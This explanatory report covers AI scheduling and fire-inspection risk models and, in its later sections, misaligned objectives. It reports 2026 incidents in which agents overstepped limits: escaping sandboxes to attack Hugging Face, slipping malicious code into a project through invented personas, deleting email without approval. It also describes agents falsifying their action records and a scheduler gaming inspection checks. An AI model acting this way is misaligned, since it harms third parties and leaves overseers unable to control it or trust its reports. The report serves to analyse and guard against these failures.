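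Cao and colleagues also simulated a single scenario in which an important machine failed. RACE-Sched wrote a new rule and finished at time 29.6, compared with 35.0 for a version that kept its original rule. For reproducibility, the benchmark runs carried out the system's two parts in turn rather than at the same time, so they are weak evidence about a live factory that has to use an outdated rule while it waits for a new one. The researchers acknowledge that RACE-Sched may need several rounds of writing and testing to respond to an unfamiliar kind of disruption.

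The sandbox protects against rules that crash or make the schedule slower, but it would favour a rule that postpones an optional inspection. In the two-job example, postponement moves the finish from hour 8 to hour 7, a 12.5% improvement that could easily pass all three tests. A smaller gap is that if the language model writes too much code, RACE-Sched cuts off the end before compiling it. The remaining code may still run without its last conditions, and the sandbox will reveal the problem only if one of its scenarios depends on them.

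### Results from real plants

Korth's study used data from a real production system with five pre-assembly lines, six final assembly lines and more than 1,000 orders a week. Four agents based on the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash turn a planner's written request into changes to the input data. They then start an exact solver, which produces the schedule, and test that schedule in a simulation of the plant.

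Korth and colleagues ran seven scenarios 20 times each and compared the results with expert planners' work. When a scenario involved one change, such as new demand or different processing times, the agents always succeeded on the first attempt. When it combined four changes, they prepared the data correctly in 90% of runs and updated the simulation correctly in 80%. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the agents got both steps right in about 72% of those runs. Every run succeeded after a person clarified the request or approved a step. But the agents asked for that help when they detected a gap, so the result is less reassuring about errors they don't detect.

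Data preparation became much faster, but this saved little time overall. In the four-change scenario, it took 84 seconds instead of 343, saving about four minutes on a task in which the solver alone can take three hours.

One of the resulting plans shows why averages aren't enough. It reduced set-up time by between 14% and 58% on four of the six final assembly lines, but increased it by 540% on line 3 because more products were to be made there, which would give that crew more than six times as much changeover work. The study tested this plan only in simulation, with constant processing times, so it can't show whether the crew could keep up without taking shortcuts. None of the solver's listed constraints concerns safety or limits anyone's working hours.

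Between 1996 and 1999, Samsung Electronics introduced a set of scheduling methods and programs called SLIM in all its semiconductor plants. The time to make a memory chip fell from more than 80 days to less than 30, according to a 2002 account by Robert Leachman and two colleagues. Leachman helped design the system, and the figures are a simple before-and-after comparison. Even so, the result shows that scheduling can greatly speed up production without machine learning or language models. The figures provide no evidence about injuries.

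### The feasibility checker

A *feasibility checker* is a small program that rejects any schedule that breaks a hard constraint, a rule with no exceptions. It works on any schedule, however it was made. For each job, it confirms that every operation appears exactly once and starts after the previous one ends. For each machine, it sorts the operations by start time and checks that none overlaps another operation or a period when the machine is out of service. These checks take a fraction of a second, even for thousands of operations, and would have rejected all three faulty plans in *REALM-Bench*.

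The checker catches only violations of constraints that someone wrote down. If nobody listed the inspection of machine B, the schedule that finishes at hour 7 passes every check. A schedule that puts peroxide next to solvent also passes if nobody listed the rule that keeps them apart.

Even a written constraint can fail if its wording is loose. Suppose the checker requires every daily plan to include an inspection. The scheduler puts it at 10 p.m., and the plan passes. At 9 p.m. an urgent order arrives, and the scheduler makes a new plan with the inspection at 10 p.m. the next day. If this happens every day, every plan contains an inspection but none takes place. The constraint has to refer to the last inspection that workers completed.

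| Hazard | Example of a constraint | Data the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Postponed inspection | Machine B can't start a job more than 24 hours after its last completed inspection | Signed records of completed inspections |
| Fatigue | Nobody works more than 48 hours in a week or starts a shift less than 11 hours after the last one | Each person's actual hours, including overtime |
| Incompatible materials | Oxidisers and flammable liquids are never in the same store | The contents of each store throughout the day |
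| Rushed changeover | Each changeover gets at least the time needed for the full procedure | Timings of the full procedure, including isolating the power |

After a breakdown, a plant may be unable to satisfy every constraint and still deliver on time. It should decide in advance which constraints the scheduler may break. A delivery date can be a soft constraint, which the scheduler may break but incurs a penalty for breaking. If a required inspection is also a soft constraint, the scheduler will break it when an order is valuable enough.

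The checker must also get its limits from somewhere the scheduler can't change. In Korth and colleagues' system, the agents can edit changeover times, because planners need to test different assumptions. If an agent enters 4 minutes instead of 40, the solver, the simulation and any checker that reads the same file will all use the wrong figure. Engineers should therefore set the limits themselves, in keeping with official advice against letting language models make safety decisions, and store them in a file the agents can't edit.

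## Fire inspection and enforcement of fire codes

Fire departments inspect buildings to check that owners keep exits clear and alarms working, as the fire code requires. Like a factory planner, a fire marshal has to schedule jobs in limited hours, and there are usually far more buildings than there is time to visit. In Washington, DC, a separate agency, the Department of Buildings, enforces housing and construction rules. Its inspectors average about six visits a day over 220 working days, according to its three-year enforcement plan, *FY26* (2026). At that pace, visiting each of the city's 144,379 main addresses once would take 109 inspectors a year.

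### From the list to the fine

To enforce fire codes, a department lists the buildings it has to inspect, ranks them, visits them, orders repairs and penalises owners who don't make them. Departments use AI systems mostly for listing and ranking.

A list of buildings to inspect can start from business records or maps. California's state fire agency uses AI mapping to track buildings, the cleared space around them and evacuation routes across 31 million acres, according to FireRescue1's *CAL FIRE turns to AI mapping to sharpen wildfire planning* (2026). To rank buildings, a model trained on past records typically gives each one a score. Cities can also rank complaints. *Illegal Conversions*, from the New York mayor's data analytics office (MODA), describes how the city's inspectors used to investigate complaints about illegally converted homes in the order they arrived, until a model picked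 out the riskiest 5% for a special task force.

People still carry out fire inspections, but software has begun to help with the paperwork. The vendor Flash Inspector (2026) sells a system in which an inspector wears a camera and describes what they see, and an AI drafts a report that cites the relevant parts of the fire code. The company claims this turns eight hours of documentation into a 15-minute review, but its announcement includes no test of accuracy. The inspector who visited the building should review the draft, because it could cite the wrong rule or omit a hazard that the inspector saw but didn't mention.

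After a visit, the department sends the owner a notice and checks the repairs. For emergency violations of Washington's housing code, inspectors must return within 3 to 7 days of the notice, according to the D.C. Council's *The District's Housing Code Inspection Process* (2024). Other staff pursue fines and argue appeals. None of the models described below orders repairs or sets fines.

### Atlanta's missing buildings

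*Firebird* (Madaio, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes an early system that both listed properties to inspect and ranked them. Before the system, Atlanta's fire inspectors received a monthly list of the properties they had visited in the same month a year earlier. New businesses were added mainly when an inspector happened to notice them, sometimes while driving to another property. The department inspected 2,573 properties a year this way.

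The researchers identified the types of business on that list, then searched business licences, liquor licences, school records and Google's map data for others of the same types. They found 19,397 more properties. The department had been inspecting 186 of the city's 507 vehicle repair shops, which store flammable materials.

Some of the 19,397 probably needed no inspection, because categories such as "miscellaneous business service" are very broad. The researchers therefore made a shorter list of 6,096, limited to the 100 types the department inspected most often. Even this shorter list would have more than tripled the number of annual inspections.

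Much of the work was matching records. City departments had no common numbering system for buildings, so the researchers compared names and addresses that were spelled differently in each database. They could give a risk score to only 5,022 of the 8,669 properties on the old and new lists combined. The other 3,647 had no score, which does not mean their risk was low. A department that sorts its list by score has to decide how to handle unscored buildings, or they will be overlooked again.

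### What predicting 71% of fires means

The researchers trained Firebird's model on fires between July 2011 and March 2014, using 58 facts about each building, and tested it on the following year. It identified 71% of that year's fires but also flagged 20% of the buildings that did not burn.

Suppose 60 of 1,000 buildings have a fire, which is about the share in Atlanta over the whole period. Firebird flags 43 of the 60, plus 188 of the other 940. Only 19% of the 231 flagged buildings have a fire, and the percentage would be lower in a single year, with fewer fires. McGuinness, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *A Building Fire Risk Prediction Validation Project*, misread Firebird's false positive rate as the share of flagged buildings that had no fire, which would mean that 80% of flagged buildings have one. Firebird is still useful, because inspecting the 23% of buildings it flags would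 reach 71% of the fires, about three times as many as inspecting the same number of buildings at random.

Atlanta began with the 69 properties that scored highest. Fifteen had gone out of business and 14 did not need a fire permit. Inspectors found 48 violations at the other 40. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether 40 ordinary inspections would have found fewer.

The model's best predictors were floor size, land area and number of units. A large apartment block has more kitchens and more people than a small one, so it will have more fires even if it complies with every rule, and an inspector can't change the number of kitchens.

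### Washington's randomised trial

*Can predictive models find apartments and businesses at risk of fires?* reports a test of whether a fire-risk model helps inspectors find violations. The Lab @ DC, a research team in Washington's city government, trained the model on past fires in commercial buildings, including apartment buildings with more than four units. The team then divided the buildings into eight groups by predicted risk. Buildings in the top three groups were far more likely to have fires than the rest.

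In the randomised evaluation, the researchers gave inspectors lists of buildings from the riskiest group of about 1,500 and encouraged them to inspect those buildings. The lists did not lead inspectors to find more fire-code violations than usual.

The researchers offer two explanations. One is that violations are common in commercial buildings, so inspectors were likely to find them wherever they went. If 60% of buildings in the top group had a violation and 55% of the others did, 100 visits to the top group would find, on average, 60 buildings with violations instead of 55. Chance could easily produce or hide that difference, and the top group could still have several times as many fires. The other explanation is that inspectors can't always enter the places where fires are most likely to start, such as apartment kitchens.

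When the researchers compared the top half of the risk scores with the bottom half, they did find more violations in the top half. Inspectors do not appear to have been randomly assigned to the two halves, which would make this weaker evidence than the main result. Still, the finding led the city to simplify the tool, which now shows inspectors a map marking each building as "high" or "low" risk instead of a number. Firefighters will also use the map to plan and rehearse for fires in high-risk buildings. This use suits the model better because it depends on predicting fires rather than violations.

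The trial counted violations, not fires prevented, so it doesn't show that visits to the riskiest buildings are wasted. A blocked exit matters more in a building that is likely to burn. The benefit of a visit depends on the risk of fire and how much of that risk an inspector can remove. If a building has a 4% chance of fire, mostly from cooking, and a visit removes a twentieth of that risk, the chance falls by 0.2 percentage points. If another building has a 1% chance, mostly from bad wiring, and a visit removes two-fifths of that risk, the chance falls by 0.4 points. The second building would be the better choice, although a fire-risk model would rank it lower.

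### Comparisons that make a ranking look good

Tests on old records have produced more impressive results than Washington's trial. In a project of Fire Underwriters Survey and the property data company Opta, McGuinness's team trained a model on Vancouver's records from 2013 to 2016 and tested it on records from 2017. Ranking buildings by the model's scores raised the share of severe violations found in the first quarter of inspections from 15% to 44%. The team also cites a similar model in New York that raised this share from 21% to 71%.

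Inspecting buildings in random order would find about 25% of severe violations in the first quarter of inspections, so the old order was worse than chance in both cities. Part of the improvement comes from that low starting point. Severe violations are also rarer than violations in general, which leaves more room for a ranking to help. This may explain some of the difference from Washington, but inspectors in Vancouver had not yet acted on the ranking.

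Chattanooga's model put 126 commercial properties in its highest risk tier. Inspectors had visited 70 of them within the previous 24 months, according to the City of Chattanooga's *New Predictive Data Model Streamlines Fire Inspection Process*, and one inspector, Shawn Hays, found the overlap reassuring. Whether he was right depends on what share of all commercial properties the department visits every two years, which the city doesn't report. If it visits half, it would have visited about 63 of the 126 by chance. The list of the 56 properties that inspectors hadn't visited in that period is more useful. The model also showed Hays which buildings in his district were oldest and which had the most automatic fire alarms, neither of which he had known.

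Pittsburgh's published results have a similar gap. Carnegie Mellon University's *Fire Risk Analysis* reports that 14 of 45 building-related fire incidents, or 31%, were in properties that the model rated medium or high risk. It compares this with the city's base rate of 0.20% for fire incidents, which measures how often incidents happen. The 31% should instead be compared with the share of all properties rated medium or high risk. If that share was 5%, the model did about six times better than chance, and if it was 30%, the model added almost nothing.

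### The housing-code model that Washington declined

An earlier model in Washington predicted violations directly. The Lab @ DC's *Can we predict housing code violations?* describes how the team built it in 2017 and 2018 from census data, tax records, permits and previous violations. Inspectors then checked the outsides of 260 rental properties where the model expected violations.

Model-guided inspections found violations 24% of the time, compared with 50% for the agency's random inspections, so the model appeared to do worse than random selection. The model-guided inspections covered only the outside of buildings, and many violations are visible only indoors, so the comparison is fair only if the random inspections had the same limit. The researchers also suspected that a change in how staff entered data had affected the results, but they could not establish the cause.

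The agency did not adopt the model, but it did adopt a by-product, a program that selects properties at random. An employee had previously picked them by hand from a spreadsheet of thousands. The 50% figure came from random inspections. Without it, a model that found violations at a quarter of its chosen buildings might have seemed quite good.

### How selective labels mislead a model

Selective labels can distort a ranking when a model learns only from inspected buildings. For example, two districts might each have 500 buildings, 10% of which have a violation. If a department inspects 200 buildings in the first district and 50 in the second, choosing them without regard to their condition, it will record about 20 violations in the first and 5 in the second.

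A naive model that treats every building without a recorded violation as safe estimates the rates at 4% and 1%. It rates the second district a quarter as risky as the first, although the two are identical. If the department divides next year's 250 visits in proportion to those rates, it sends 200 to the first district and 50 to the second. The new records then look like the old ones and seem to confirm the model.

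Counting violations per inspection works in this example, since 20 out of 200 and 5 out of 50 are both 10%. It fails when inspectors don't choose buildings at random. Suppose all 50 visits in the second district follow complaints, and 20 of those buildings have violations. The rate per visit is 40%, but only 30 of the other 450 buildings have violations, or about 7%. A model trained on the complaint visits would greatly overestimate the risk in the rest of the district.

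Inspection records can also understate violations. About half of the DC Department of Buildings' housing inspections in the 2025 fiscal year followed complaints. The department warns that complaints favour people with the information, resources and trust to make them. Buildings where tenants are afraid of the landlord may have more violations but fewer records of them.

Records can also be missing for reasons unrelated to the building. Carey (2026) writes in *Calif. firefighters halt private property inspections after attacks* that Oakland's fire department limited its wildfire vegetation inspections to public property in July 2026, after firefighters reported attacks and intimidation. A model trained on later records could wrongly predict that private land has no dangerous vegetation. Even completed inspections may not be comparable. The D.C. Council found that Washington's housing inspectors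 had a checklist in a mobile app but didn't use it to guide their inspections, so two inspectors could record the same building differently.

Models trained on fires largely avoid this problem, because a fire department hears about most serious fires whether or not it has inspected the building. Their drawback is that an inspector may be unable to remove the cause of a fire, as in Washington's trial.

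### Paterson's 856 unknown buildings

In *Improving Fire Safety Through Prioritized Fire Inspections*, Aalto, Choudhury and colleagues predicted violations instead of fires. Their model for Paterson, New Jersey, recommends 100 properties a month for inspection, chosen from businesses and homes for three or more families. They tested it on records from June 2025 to June 2026, when it would have made 1,200 recommendations.

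The department had inspected only 344 of the 1,200, without the model's advice. About 29% of the 344, or roughly 100, had a severe violation. These accounted for 66% of all the severe violations the department found that year, compared with 56% for the best simple rule the researchers tried. If each property counts once, the model identified about 15 more properties than the rule that year.

Nobody knows the condition of the other 856. If none of them had a severe violation, the model was right about 8% of the time, and if all of them did, it was right about 80% of the time. The 29% rate is a poor guide to the true rate within that range, because Paterson's inspectors focus on properties with complaints or registered violations, which are probably worse than average. The 66% figure also leaves out violations inspectors never found.

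Aalto and colleagues say that properties nobody has inspected should not be treated as safe. They recommend a field test focused on buildings that the model identifies but the department has rarely or never visited. That test would show whether the model finds hazards the department is missing. Inspectors would also need to visit buildings with low scores to find hazards the model misses.

### Random inspections

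The best remedy is to choose some buildings at random, whatever their score. In the example with two districts, the department could make 50 of its 250 annual visits this way, 25 in each district. After four years it would have visited 100 random buildings in each district and would expect about 10 violations in each, with chance typically moving each count by about three. If the first district were four times as risky, the counts might be 16 and 4, a gap that chance would rarely produce if the rates were equal.

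Random visits also show how much a model misses. Suppose a department inspects its 200 highest-ranked buildings and finds violations in 60. It then visits 50 at random from the remaining 1,000 and finds violations in 3. Each of the 50 represents 20 buildings, so about 60 of the 1,000 probably have violations, and the ranked inspections found only about half of the total. Counting only the recorded violations would put that share at 60 out of 63, or 95%. The estimate is rough, because the 3 could easily have been 1 or 6, but more random visits would improve it.

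If targeted visits find a violation 30% of the time and random ones 10%, a department that replaces 50 targeted visits a year with random ones will find about 10 fewer violations. A department under pressure will be tempted to cut the random visits, especially when the model seems to work well.

In 2017, a city in Alberta launched a model that ranks about 15,000 properties the city had inspected every year or two, according to Apolitical, a website where public servants share their projects. The city says the model catches about 90% of failures and allows far fewer inspections. If the 90% comes from a period when inspectors visited nearly every property, it is more trustworthy than Paterson's 66%. But once the city stops visiting low-scoring buildings, it can no longer check the figure. The project's advice is to keep inspecting some of them to provide training data.

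### When a score binds an owner

A ranking that only suggests which building to inspect next has a limited effect on owners, because any penalty depends on what the inspector finds. The ranking has more effect when the law attaches duties to it. The D.C. Council's *Proactive Inspection Program Act of 2024* (2024), which covers Washington's housing code, requires the director of the buildings department to use an algorithm to place every rental property with three or more units in one of two tiers. Inspectors visit Tier 1 properties at least every two years and Tier 2 properties at least every six. Over 12 years, a Tier 1 property gets at least six inspections and a Tier 2 property at least two.

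The six-year limit guarantees every building a visit whatever its score, and it slowly fills gaps in the records.

The department must tell owners their tier and the specific criteria behind it, but owners cannot appeal the classification. The best argument for this rule is that an inspection isn't a punishment. An owner with a safe building loses some time, and an owner who is fined can contest the fine. Appeals over tiers would also take staff away from inspections. But if the city mistakenly attaches another building's violations to an owner's address, as could easily happen with data like Atlanta's, the owner may face extra inspections for years. A city could let owners correct factual errors without letting them dispute the ranking itself.

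Giving useful reasons limits the kind of model an agency can use. Firebird's researchers could list their model's most important factors, but the list was an average over the whole model and didn't explain any one building's score. A points system is easier to explain. If an unresolved violation adds three points and a lapsed licence adds two, an owner can recalculate the score and spot a mistake. The DC act is compatible with such a system, since it requires the director to specify a weight for each factor. An agency may lose some accuracy, but Paterson's results suggest the loss can be modest, as the best simple rule captured 56% of known severe violations, compared with 66% for the model.

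The act also requires a report on the algorithm's accuracy, including its *precision*, the share of flagged buildings that really have violations, and its *recall*, the share of all buildings with violations that it flags. Estimating recall reliably requires visits to low-scoring buildings. The report may come long after the algorithm is in use, because the act takes effect only when the city funds it, and in September 2024 the D.C. Code still labeled its *Proactive inspection algorithm evaluation report* section "Not funded". The department was already using an algorithm to choose buildings by then, according to the DC Department of Buildings' *Office of Residential Inspection Written Testimony* (2024). In the 2026 fiscal year, it began adding more of the act's factors.

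A violation notice should rest on a condition that an inspector saw at that address, not just on a risk tier. Citing a high risk score as evidence would penalise the owner for resembling other owners. The department issued 16,089 notices in the 2025 fiscal year, about one for every four enforcement inspections, and owners can appeal them. If software drafts the notice, the inspector should confirm the location, the condition and the code section before signing, because the owner has to know what to repair.

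### Owners who learn what the model looks at

Owners can respond to a ranking. *Fire Code Inspection and Compliance* models owners and inspection agencies as players in a game. In a simple version, an owner who cares only about money makes a repair if it costs less than the fine multiplied by the chance of an inspection. If the repair costs $2,000 and the fine is $5,000, the owner makes the repair only if that chance is above 40%. An owner who learns that the building ranks low, with a 10% chance of an inspection, saves money by waiting.

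Random inspections give every owner some chance of being inspected, but they are a weak deterrent by themselves. If that chance is 5%, the fine would have to exceed $40,000 to make a $2,000 repair worthwhile. Most owners also have reason to fear a fire or a lawsuit, so this calculation overstates how many would put off the repair.

The 12 factors in the DC act are public, and owners can change some of them but not others. An owner can reduce the time violations go unrepaired by making repairs sooner. Owners can also pay overdue property taxes or change the legal structure of the company that holds the licence, without touching the building. If those factors have large weights, a landlord who attends to them but neglects the building can move down the ranking while the wiring gets worse. Owners cannot change the area's childhood asthma rate or its share of low-income residents. These area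 factors may direct inspectors to tenants who are less likely to complain, but they can also put two identical, equally well-kept buildings in different tiers.

Keeping the factors secret would make it harder for owners to get useful reasons, and it might not work for long, because a company with hundreds of buildings could infer the factors by comparing the buildings that inspectors visit with those they don't. It is safer to publish the factors, give little weight to those that owners can change on paper, and compare the scores with the results of random visits.

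Advance notice creates a similar problem. The act requires the department to post a list of properties and units at least 60 days before inspecting them. This suits housing defects such as a leaking roof, because the warning may prompt the owner to fix it. If a fire department copied the rule, an owner who had chained an exit shut could remove the chain before the inspection and put it back the next day.

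## What a wrong or misaligned objective would do in each task

A landlord can move down a risk ranking by paying overdue taxes while the wiring decays, exploiting the difference between what the model scores and what the city wants. A similar difference could arise in all five tasks. A system's owner should look for it before delegating the task, because it determines which limits the system needs.

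### Working out the worst failure

To see what a wrong objective would do, a reviewer can state in one sentence what the system counts, assume that it optimises that quantity perfectly and ignores everything else, and ask which protections would lower its score. A signal optimiser that counts only vehicle delay scores better when pedestrians wait, and a factory scheduler that counts only finishing times scores better when inspections are delayed. An air traffic flow planner that counts only delay would fill every sector to its forecast limit, leaving controllers no spare capacity when a storm arrives early. A tractor scored on hectares per day scores lower whenever it stops for a shape that might be a person. If a fire department scores a model on the number of violations inspectors find, the model scores better by sending them to a building with ten missing signs than to one with a single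 chained exit.

The last step is to follow each of these through to an injury.

| | Traffic signals | Air traffic flow planning | Driverless tractor | Factory scheduling | Fire inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst failure | Pedestrians give up waiting and cross on red | Too many aircraft reach one sector | The tractor runs over a worker | A machine fails after a long-overdue inspection | A building with a blocked exit gets no visit |
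| People at risk | Pedestrians, then drivers | Passengers and crew | Field workers and passers-by | Operators and maintenance crews | Residents and firefighters |
| Time from decision to harm | Minutes | Hours | Seconds | Weeks or months | Years |
| Visibility | The collision is obvious, its cause less so | Obvious to the sector's controller | Obvious | Hidden until the machine fails | Hidden until a fire, and often afterwards |
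| Can people reverse the decision in time? | Yes, at the next cycle | Usually, by holding or rerouting aircraft | Rarely | Yes, if they notice | Yes, if they notice |
| Does an independent safety layer stop it? | It stops conflicting greens but not long waits | No device does; controllers keep aircraft apart | Partly; a bumper works only on contact | Only if the checker includes the right constraint | Only a rule that requires visits regardless of score |
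| Can one fault strike many sites? | Yes, where junctions share software | Yes, through a shared national forecast | Yes, in every tractor with the same detector | Yes, where plants share a scheduler | Yes, across a whole city's list |

The table lists possible failures, not how often they happen. Current methods fail too. For example, human planners postpone inspections when orders are late. A severe possible failure is a reason not to hand a task to an AI system if the system would make that failure more likely, or harder to catch, than it is today.

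### Fast accidents and slow omissions

Devices can detect dangerous actions, so hardware already limits many of the fast failures, but it can't detect that nobody carried out an inspection. This protection is incomplete, as the table shows, but an engineer can test it without knowing anything about the AI system's objective.

The difference also affects how much harm accumulates. If a tractor injures someone, the farm stops it that day and the maker may stop every tractor of that model. But suppose a ranking wrongly leaves 2,000 buildings unvisited, and this doubles each building's yearly chance of a fatal fire from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Over ten years the city should expect four fatal fires in those buildings instead of two. Even without the error, there would be about a one in seven chance of four or more, so ten years of fire records wouldn't reliably reveal it.

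Slow failures are easy to correct at any point before the fire or the breakdown, but only if someone looks for them. A plant manager can ask each week for the date of every machine's last completed inspection, and a fire department can visit some low-scoring buildings. Neither would learn much from the AI system's own performance figures, which can keep improving while the omissions accumulate.

### Three ways an objective can be wrong

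People use "misaligned" for several different faults, and the remedies differ. All of them could arise on a farm with driverless tractors.

An objective is *misspecified* when the people who built the system asked for the wrong thing. Suppose engineers train a detector on a million images, 100 of which contain a person, and count every mistake equally. A detector that never reports a person makes 100 mistakes and is 99.99% accurate. One that finds all 100 people but also reports 500 bushes as people makes 500 mistakes, so training favours the first detector. The engineers can fix this by giving a missed person far more weight than a false stop.

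A *learned proxy* can appear even when the objective is right. If every worker in the training images wore an orange vest, the detector may have learned to find orange instead of people. Such a detector will do well on test images from the same farm but miss a worker in a brown coat. Changing the weights won't help, because nothing in the images separates people from vests. The engineers need pictures of people without vests and vests without people.

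In a *knowing departure*, the system has a clear instruction and acts against it. For example, a language-model agent that dispatches tractors might be told not to restart one until a person confirms that the field is clear. The agent notes the instruction in its written reasoning, then restarts the tractor anyway to finish before dark. "Knowing" means only that the agent mentions the limit in its written reasoning before breaking it. The term doesn't imply that the agent is conscious, and the reasoning it writes may not be the real cause of its action. The remedy is to restrict what the agent can do.

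| System | Misspecified objective | Learned proxy | Knowing departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal optimiser that searches for timing plans | Yes | Only through a learned forecast that it uses | No |
| Risk model that ranks buildings | Yes | Yes | No |
| Language-model agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A signal controller trained by reinforcement learning can learn a proxy for its intended objective, as can the fire-risk model. The risk model is most likely to treat frequent past inspections as a sign of danger, because its labels are selective: violations are recorded only where inspectors have looked. Neither system can knowingly depart from instructions, because neither receives any. The controller turns numbers into a timing choice, and the risk model turns them into a score. If a city let an AI agent edit the signal optimiser's objective or the records behind the fire-risk ranking, the combined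 system could fail in any of the ways that the agent can, even though the optimiser would still be narrow.

An agent that obeys a stranger's hidden instructions is a different problem from an agent with a wrong objective. Three US agencies drew this distinction in October 2026 guidance on "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies treat actions caused by hostile instructions as instructed, so those belong with attacks. The agencies list the unauthorised use of physical actuators, the parts that move equipment, as an example of a control incident. They consider such an event possible, but the example isn't evidence that one has happened.

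### Agents that left their assigned scope in 2026

The evidence that AI systems can knowingly depart from what they were meant to do grew considerably in 2026, mostly through tests that AI developers and a government institute ran on their own computers.

In July, OpenAI was testing several models on cybersecurity problems. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices to read the agents' records. They found that agents had recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway.

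The agents were looking for a way to pass their test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks they discussed came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. OpenAI also found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced it. The incident is therefore hard to classify as a single kind of wrong objective. The training rewarded cheating that its designers had failed to exclude, and the model may have learned to seek a passing score by any means. Some agents wrote that an action was probably unauthorised and then took it, while others refused to take part and a few tried to stop the rest.

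In the second case, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, which occurred in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, most in one sustained effort by a single agent. In the most serious incident, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to argue for it. A volunteer maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but said that in several incidents the margin was narrow and rested on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

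The AISI case is weaker evidence than the July incident that an agent knowingly departed from what was intended. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and some of the instructions wrongly implied that the challenge had no legitimate solution. AISI can't say when the agent understood that its actions were real. Still, in some runs the agent behaved this way even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

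The third case is GPT-6.1 Astra, a model OpenAI had planned to release in October. On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved the model because in internal tests it sometimes went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back and didn't always report accurately what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had also become less likely to give up on hard tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permissions while still letting it push through obstacles (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*).

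Newer models aren't worse in every respect. OpenAI says that the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which it did release, stays within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both could be true, because a model may get better at respecting most limits and worse at respecting one. A buyer who saw only the developer's summary wouldn't know which one had got worse.

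None of this evidence gives a failure rate for ordinary use. *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that researchers at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon universities found agents exceeding their authority in 19.2% of test runs, but that rate depends on how often the test gives agents a reason to overstep. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a survey in which 65% of companies had seen agents do this, which doesn't show how often it happens per task.

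Public reports often leave out the cause. The security company Manifold collected 59 incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators hadn't intended. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. For the rest, an outsider may be unable to tell whether the instruction was badly written or the agent ignored a good one.

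### What carries over to infrastructure

None of these agents was running traffic signals, air traffic flow planning, farm machinery, a factory or a fire inspection programme. Many were doing cybersecurity tests, where the assigned task is to break into software. Both OpenAI and AISI had also left out protections that customers normally get. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same test could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions. The July incident is therefore a poor guide to how often a commercial scheduling assistant would misbehave, and it provides no evidence about a genetic algorithm that times traffic lights.

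Some of the circumstances in the tests also occur in these jobs, including tasks that are impossible to complete. After a breakdown, a factory may have no schedule that meets every delivery date and every safety constraint. A fire department may have a legal duty to make 6,000 visits but only enough staff for 2,000. If an agent must deliver a complete plan and can edit the records, the tests give reason to expect shortcuts such as marking a visit as done when it never took place. The agent needs to be able to report, without penalty, that the task can't be done.

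False reports would do the most damage in the slow tasks, where a record is often the only evidence that the work took place. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR's team evaluated, agents falsified part of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale. If an agent writes both the schedule and the inspection log, a checker that relies on the log will miss inspections that the agent falsely recorded.

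An AI system can also lose track of limits given to it as instructions. According to SmarterArticles, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an email agent to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. It did so for weeks on a small test inbox. On her much larger real inbox, the instruction seems to have dropped out of the model's working memory, and the agent began deleting messages without her approval. This was probably closer to a malfunction than to knowing disobedience. A factory could have the same problem if it tested an agent on one production line and then put it in charge of the whole plant.

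Developers train and test scheduling and traffic agents largely in simulators, and live data can look much like simulated data. An agent that treats a real plant as another exercise might take risks that would be harmless in a simulator. Anthropic found a similar problem when it investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its Claude models: Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet.

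People can intervene soon enough to prevent harm in some of these tasks but not in others. On 20 September, when an OpenAI agent in training got around a restriction on internet access, monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. That would be fast enough to withdraw a four-week production plan, but a tractor can run someone over in seconds. The earlier incident took much longer to recognise. An OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and the internet in late May, about seven weeks before a security alert exposed the July attack.

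### How much misalignment should worry an owner

There is a good case for treating misalignment as a minor concern in these five fields. Most of the systems in use are optimisers or predictors, and an engineer can list every possible output. A fixed minimum crossing time protects pedestrians whatever the reason for a bad timing plan. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that even Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who warns of significant losses of control over AI, said in November that the events so far had occurred in cyberspace. A traffic department has few engineers, and looking for hidden aims in a formula would take time they need for checking the length of the yellow light.

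The opposing argument is that organisations are connecting general agents to operations faster than anyone can verify the agents' aims. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, the US National Security Agency says that organisations increasingly integrate AI into operational technology. That statement also covers narrow tools, so it doesn't show how many of the new systems are agents. But language models already choose signal phases at ten Chinese junctions, and in one study they prepare data for a factory's solver. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that the consultancy Booz Allen found general models could find their way around unfamiliar industrial systems in an isolated laboratory and move equipment within minutes.

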